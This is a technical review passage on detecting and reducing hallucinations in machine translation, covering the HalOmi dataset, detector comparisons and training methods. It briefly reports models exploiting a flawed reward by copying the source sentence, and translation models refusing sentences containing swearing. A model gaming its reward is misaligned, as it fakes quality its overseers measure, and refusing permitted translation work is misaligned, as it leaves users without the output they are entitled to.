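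Dale and colleagues describe ALTI as on par with COMET-QE at reducing hallucinations. Both have a rate of 22%, but this does not prove that they are equally effective. LaBSE's six-point lead had a p-value of 0.01, which implies a standard error of just over two points. If the comparison between ALTI and COMET-QE was about as precise, the data would be compatible with a true difference of four points in either direction. ALTI also produced five points fewer correct translations than COMET-QE, though this gap was not significant either (p = 0.12).

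The labels are uncertain because the annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.57. The results also depend on the choice of test sentences. Dropout with COMET-QE produced correct translations for 85% of the sentences in Guerreiro's test but only 54% here, where more than half of the original translations were hallucinations. Even with LaBSE, 44% of the rewritten translations still had some error. The drop in hallucinations is the clearest result because it is far larger than any of these uncertainties. ALTI's contribution to it may matter most for languages that no external model covers well.

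### Training the errors away

Rewriting translations at the time of use requires the system to check every translation and run the model several more times whenever it finds a problem. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) moved the procedure into training in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*. They had ALMA-7B-R, a language model specialised in translation, translate millions of English news sentences into five languages. To find hallucinations, they used BLASER 2.0-QE, a quality estimator that compares the meaning of source and translation on a scale from 1 to 5. Costa-jussà co-authored the paper that introduced BLASER. For each hallucination, Tang and colleagues generated 40 alternatives and used LaBSE to choose one, which removed 99.6% of the hallucinations, more than any other method they tried.

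The bad and good translations were then paired for preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the good version more probable and the bad one less so. The average hallucination rate fell from 0.127% to 0.005%, or from an average of 599 hallucinations per target language to 24 on the same test sentences. In French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data, the rate fell from 0.273% to 0.030%. Training on these pairs alone reduced general quality by one COMET point, but mixing in ordinary preference data recovered most of the loss.

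These rates depend on BLASER, which was used both to select the training pairs and to grade the result. With a looser threshold that counts more translations as hallucinations, the rate fell from 1.067% to 0.271%, a reduction of about 75% instead of 96%. Between 58% and 86% of the original model's hallucinations, depending on the language, were oscillatory, meaning they repeated phrases, so the reduction is weaker evidence about fluent sentences on the wrong subject. The older approach of rewriting the original model's hallucinations at the time of use would have left a rate of 0.002%, which training came close to but did not beat.

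In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that quality estimators often give high scores to fluent translations that lose or invent part of the content. To train a model to avoid these partial errors, their method generates eight candidates for each source sentence and multiplies each quality score by a faithfulness factor, from 1.0 for a full match down to 0.1 for none. A fluent candidate with a score of 90 and a factor of 0.3 drops to 27, below a plainer but complete one with a score of 75. The method also takes the model's confidence into account. Training then pairs the best candidate with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, so that the model also learns from less obvious errors.

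For a nine-billion-parameter model, coverage (the share of the source's content that the translation preserves) rose from 96.09 to 97.87 out of 100. The share of translations with partial errors fell by about 51%, to 3.0%. On 450 translations that deliberately included difficult cases, human experts judged 89.11% fully faithful, up from 72.67%. The human result is more persuasive because another language model calculated coverage, and coverage measures lost content more directly than invented content. Wang and colleagues tested only English paired with Chinese, German and Japanese, and left languages with little data to future work.

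Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained models for about 100 languages. When they used a flawed quality score as the reward in reinforcement learning, some models learned to repeat the source sentence, which received a perfect score. They therefore added a reward for word alignment, based on the share of words in the translation that have a counterpart in the source, which falls when the model invents words, and the share of source words that have a counterpart in the translation, which falls when it omits them. A separate check penalises output in the wrong language. For their best model, the average rating from a language-model judge rose from 57.25 to 67.03 across more than 1,400 translation directions, although that rating measures overall quality, not the number of hallucinations.

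Developers can also remove errors before training. *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation* (2026) filters machine-generated training translations with LaBSE, COMET and BLEU to limit the hallucinations and omissions a model could learn from them.

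## HalOmi: testing the detectors in 18 translation directions

Dale and colleagues had found ALTI about twice as precise as Seq-Logprob at catching fully detached hallucinations in German-English translation, but they had tested only one small model. They repeated the comparison in 18 translation directions with HalOmi, a dataset they presented at the EMNLP conference in December 2023. It pairs English with five languages that have plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three that have little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). It also includes Spanish-Yoruba, a "zero-shot" pair, meaning that NLLB-200's training data paired both languages with English but not with each other.

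### Building the dataset

Dale and colleagues translated everything with the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200, the smallest version and potentially the one most prone to hallucinate. Their clean text came from FLORES-200, a standard set of test sentences. Because NLLB-200 rarely hallucinates on such text in major languages, they added comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which contain slang, typos and fragments. They used no comments when translating from the three low-resource languages into English or between Spanish and Yoruba.

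They then chose translations for annotation in three ways. For English-Spanish, they picked 41 of the 153 at random, 64 by random sampling weighted towards suspicious detector scores, and 48 from among the worst-scoring translations. The share of errors in HalOmi therefore doesn't reflect how often NLLB-200 fails in ordinary use. But the selection was fairer to ALTI than the German-English one, because it used both ALTI and Seq-Logprob, along with six other measures.

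Two professional translators per language had to pass a 15-item test before starting. Five of the items were ordinary mistranslations, which they had to distinguish from hallucinations using the guidelines' three questions about links in meaning. One translator labelled the data and the other reviewed the labels. Because they did not work independently, there is no agreement figure to compare with the kappa of 0.45 for strong detachment in German-English.

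The labels grade errors as word-level, partial or full, depending on the number of words affected. After discarding incomprehensible translations and faulty annotations, the team had 144 to 197 pairs per direction and 2,865 in total.

*Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues, 2024) reports hallucinations in 13% of the translations in the ten high-resource directions and 40% in the six low-resource ones. Full hallucinations make up 56% of the high-resource hallucinations and 22% of the low-resource ones. Dale and colleagues report that, for low-resource pairs, hallucinations are more common in translations from English than into it. The counts support this for full hallucinations, but not when hallucinations of all sizes are counted together, and only the translations from English include the noisier comments.

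Many of the severe errors come from fragments. For example, the model translated the single word "Oh" into Spanish as "¿Por qué no lo haces?" (why don't you do it?). Its ALTI score of 0.37 and Seq-Logprob score of −2.18 were both suspicious. ALTI correctly ranked this translation as more suspicious than the correct output "Kemet.", but Seq-Logprob ranked them the other way around, probably because "Kemet." is short and consists of a rare word.

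Other labels are debatable. One sentence describes Newt Gingrich as a former "Speaker of the House", and the Spanish translation uses the chamber's full name, "Cámara de Representantes". The annotators marked "de Representantes" as hallucinated. With an ALTI score of 0.64 and a LaBSE similarity of 0.96, neither detector flagged the translation, and many readers would agree that it contains no hallucination.

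### A score for graded errors

HalOmi's version of ROC AUC is the share of translation pairs with different labels that a detector ranks correctly. Suppose one translation is a full hallucination with an ALTI score of 0.30, one is a partial hallucination with 0.55, and two are sound, with 0.50 and 0.65. Five pairs count, because the two sound translations have the same label. The detector ranks four of the five pairs correctly but ranks the partial hallucination as safer than the first sound translation, so its ROC AUC is 4/5, or 0.80.

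The team scores each direction separately and then averages. English-Russian, with five hallucinations, counts as much as English-Manipuri, with 119.

### The German-English ranking does not hold

The table gives the average scores for detecting hallucinations. The breakdown by language group comes from *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024), which lists the scores for every direction.

| Detector | High-resource | Low-resource | Spanish-Yoruba | All 18 |
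|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob (internal) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| ALTI (internal) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Attn-OT (attention-based) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| LaBSE (external) | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| BLASER-QE (external) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The HalOmi results reverse the earlier German-English ranking, in which ALTI scored above Seq-Logprob. Dale and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to earlier work drawing conclusions from a single language pair. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking also reverses within German-English, where Seq-Logprob scores 0.90 in HalOmi and ALTI 0.80. In English-German, ALTI leads by 0.97 to 0.85. The model, texts and selection method had also changed, and each of these two directions has only about 15 hallucinations.

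ALTI's deficit also depends heavily on English-Russian, where it scored 0.36 and Seq-Logprob scored 0.95, based on five hallucinations. Without that direction, the averages would be about 0.77 for ALTI and 0.78 for Seq-Logprob. ALTI's lead did not carry over to HalOmi, but there is too little data to establish that Seq-Logprob is better.

Attn-OT fails much more clearly. This detector compares how a model spreads its attention over the source with the pattern in a large collection of good translations. It uses optimal transport, which measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. On the German-English data it had scored 0.87, ahead of ALTI and Seq-Logprob. Dale and colleagues reproduced the original results to within two points on the original data, so their implementation is unlikely to be at fault.

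One possible cause is that NLLB-200 puts most of its attention on the end-of-sentence token, but excluding that token barely helped. The type of error may matter more. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that the method was especially good at finding oscillatory hallucinations, which made up almost all the errors in its Nepali-English test. For HalOmi, the team prevented the model from repeating any sequence of four tokens, which must have suppressed many oscillatory hallucinations.

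### Do internal detectors win in low-resource languages?

Dale and colleagues conclude that internal detectors outperform external ones where training data are scarce, since an external model trained on little Kashmiri cannot evaluate a Kashmiri translation. The clearest example is XNLI, whose average score for detecting hallucinations and omissions together falls from 0.79 in high-resource directions to 0.52 in low-resource ones, which is close to guessing.

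BLASER-QE, however, is external and has the best low-resource score in the table, eight points above ALTI. It builds on SONAR, a set of sentence vectors for about 200 languages, and was trained on about 123,000 human-rated translations. An external detector therefore needs exposure to the languages it checks. If a suitable one exists, the remaining reason to use an internal detector is that it needs less computation.

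The internal detectors also do worse in low-resource directions. Seq-Logprob's score on hallucinations drops from 0.88 to 0.70, only a little less than LaBSE's drop from 0.89 to 0.66. Part of each drop is probably due to the mix of errors, since low-resource hallucinations are more often partial, and partial ones are harder to distinguish from good translations. On Spanish-Yoruba, no detector in the table scores above 0.66.

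### Omissions and single words

For omissions, the team tested only translations without hallucinations. ALTI<sup>T</sup>, which measures how much each source token was used, had the highest average of the detectors they compared, at 0.77. Attn-OT averaged 0.70 and was far more useful here than for hallucinations. Seq-Logprob averaged 0.56, and ALTI averaged 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

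Huang and colleagues observe that many omissions in HalOmi come from translations that stopped early. This favors ALTI<sup>T</sup>, which partly measures length. Its lead also comes from lower-resource directions, because in high-resource directions BLASER-QE scored 0.80 and ALTI<sup>T</sup> 0.78.

The annotators had marked the affected words as well as whole sentences, so Dale and colleagues could also test detection word by word. They gave each word the worst score among its tokens. To find omitted source words, they swapped source and translation and ran the model in reverse.

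At the word level, ALTI detects hallucinations better than model confidence does, scoring 0.78 to 0.70 on average and 0.87 to 0.73 in high-resource languages. On omissions, both score 0.78 in Huang's figures. ALTI's better results on single words fit the earlier explanation that it is weak on partial hallucinations because averaging over the whole sentence hides a few unsupported words.

The two signals produce different errors. Confidence tends to be low at the beginning of a sentence or word, where many continuations are possible. Source contribution tends to be low at the end of a word, because the model can finish a word it has started without using the source. A simple regression that combined the two signals did noticeably better than either alone.

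The team also tried a contrastive score, the difference between a token's log-probability with the real source and with an empty one. If a word has a probability of 0.50 with the source and 0.45 without it, the difference is only 0.11, which suggests the model would have written the word anyway. If the probability without the source is 0.01, the difference is 3.9. In high-resource languages, this score detected hallucinated words better than ordinary log-probability.

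### When the errors are artificial

The choice of data can reverse these conclusions. ALTI beats Seq-Logprob on artificial hallucinations, which the team provoked by weakening the model's link to the source, but not on natural ones. For omissions, ALTI<sup>T</sup> fell from 0.77 on natural data to 0.62 on artificial data, where XNLI overtook it with 0.69. The team then matched the two datasets so that each had the same number of every type of error from every direction and text source. ALTI still scored higher than Seq-Logprob on artificial hallucinations (0.83 to 0.76) and lower on natural ones (0.77 to 0.81).

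This is a reason for caution about the Sinhala-English detector that Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) built in *Fact over Fiction*. HalOmi doesn't include that language pair. They corrupted correct English translations, for example by swapping names or changing numbers, and trained a model to find the altered words. It scored 0.97 on held-out examples of the same kind, against 0.88 for both log-probability and LaBSE. They then ran it on natural output from eight translation systems. Of 1,485 translations from the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, it flagged 51, including 22 that neither log-probability nor LaBSE flagged. These 22 may be confident hallucinations that the other signals miss, but nobody has labelled them, and the detector is known to flag harmless paraphrases.

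### Later detectors on the same data

Because the detectors fail on different translations, *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* combines them. Its method, STARE, rescales each detector's score to a common range, uses the result as a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. On HalOmi's high-resource languages, STARE reached an ROC AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.888 for LaBSE, the best single detector. Combining only internal detectors gave 0.899. When set to catch 90% of hallucinations, however, STARE wrongly flagged 28.85% of the other translations, almost the same as the 28.86% for Seq-Logprob alone.

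It is also unclear which data these figures describe. The STARE team reports over 3,000 sentences, nearly 35% of them hallucinated, but HalOmi has only 1,537 natural translations in the same ten directions, 13% of them hallucinated. The team most likely included the translations from the weakened model, which would also explain why its scores for ALTI and Attn-OT are higher than those on the natural data. The 0.912 is therefore not comparable with the scores in the table above.

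OTTAWA, by Huang and colleagues, detects words that have no counterpart in the other language. It represents each source and target word as a LaBSE vector and uses optimal transport to match the two sets at the lowest total distance. Ordinary aligners are built on the assumption that nearly every word has a counterpart, so they will match a hallucinated "dog" to "cat" if there is no better match. OTTAWA adds an empty "null" word, normally placed at the median distance between source and target words. If that distance is 0.6 and a target word's nearest source word is 0.8 away, matching the target word to the null word adds less to the total distance. A target word matched to the null word suggests a hallucination, and a source word matched to it suggests an omission.

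OTTAWA averaged 0.79 on hallucinations, behind BLASER-QE's 0.83, and 0.79 on omissions, slightly ahead of ALTI<sup>T</sup>. Standard optimal transport, which lacks the null word, scored only 0.72 on hallucinations. OTTAWA needs no access to the translation model, and it can tell the two types of error apart, which a single LaBSE similarity score cannot do. Its hallucination score falls to 0.67 in low-resource languages, a weakness it inherits from LaBSE.

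Benkirane and colleagues asked eight large language models whether each translation contained a hallucination. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. In high-resource directions, Llama3-70B scored 0.63 and BLASER-QE scored 0.46. In low-resource directions, Claude Sonnet was the best language model and did about as well as BLASER-QE. When the models had to grade severity instead, BLASER-QE had a ranking score of 0.81, against 0.65 for the best language model.

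The yes-or-no test seems to put BLASER-QE at a disadvantage, because the team set its threshold on German-English pairs and it then missed many hallucinations in low-resource languages. The ranking test seems to put the language models at a disadvantage, because they could give only four labels, so many translations tied. One model scored 0.04 in English-Manipuri, far below what guessing would score, which suggests that ties counted as errors. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable.

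### Translators that are language models

Every translation in HalOmi comes from one encoder-decoder model, which Dale and colleagues name as a limit on their results. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* had already shown in 2023 that language models can fail differently. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on English sentences with small errors added. The resulting failures were often in the wrong language, contained extra material, or were not translations at all. One output stated that the text was an English sentence and so could not be translated into Vietnamese. Sampling again removed almost all of these failures.

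In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (April 2026), Vasileva and Sim describe outputs they see at the commercial translation provider Language Weaver. Some are refusals, such as an apology for not translating a sentence containing swearing. Others add a phrase like "Certainly!" to a correct translation. The hardest to catch add only a word or two that fit the context. For example, one English sentence mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation adds North Korea.

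A detector that compares overall meaning will rarely detect such an addition, and LaBSE proved inadequate in their early experiments. They tried an aligner that flags any two consecutive target words without a source counterpart. It found 17 of 22 small additions in 197 English-Italian translations but also raised 59 false alarms. Their own quality estimator raised no false alarms but found only four of the 22 additions.

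Some additions improve a translation. Italian readers may not know that "NSW" means New South Wales, and in "Al's was around the corner", "Al's shop" is clearer than "Al's". Professional translators make such changes on purpose, but a strict reading of HalOmi's guidelines could count them as hallucinations, like the full name of the House of Representatives. Vasileva and Sim class only three of the 59 false alarms as clear cases of such additions. Most of the rest involve alignment mistakes or differences in how the two languages phrase things.

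BLASER 3, which Alastruey and colleagues introduced in 2026, extends external detection to far more languages and systems. It uses a small network of nine million parameters to compare sentence vectors that cover over 1,600 source languages. The team trained it on 1.6 million human ratings and ten million synthetic ones. To make the synthetic ratings, they had five models translate two million sentences and scored the results against human translations, which they withheld from BLASER 3.

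On a new test set covering 77 directions, BLASER 3's correlation with human ratings was 0.55, up from 0.44 for BLASER 2. It also outperformed MetricX-24, a strong competing metric, but only on translations from languages other than English. On translations from English, BLASER 3 scored 0.46 and MetricX-24 0.47. The human ratings describe overall quality, so these results don't show how well BLASER 3 would separate hallucinations from lesser errors.

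It can also give a high score to a good translation in the wrong language, a flaw that matters for language-model translators. To correct for this, the team multiplies the score by a language identifier's confidence that the output is in the requested language. A translation with a quality score of 0.9 and a language confidence of 0.1 then drops to 0.09. In a broader comparison of metrics, this correction raised BLASER 3's correlation with human ratings from 0.474 to 0.523.
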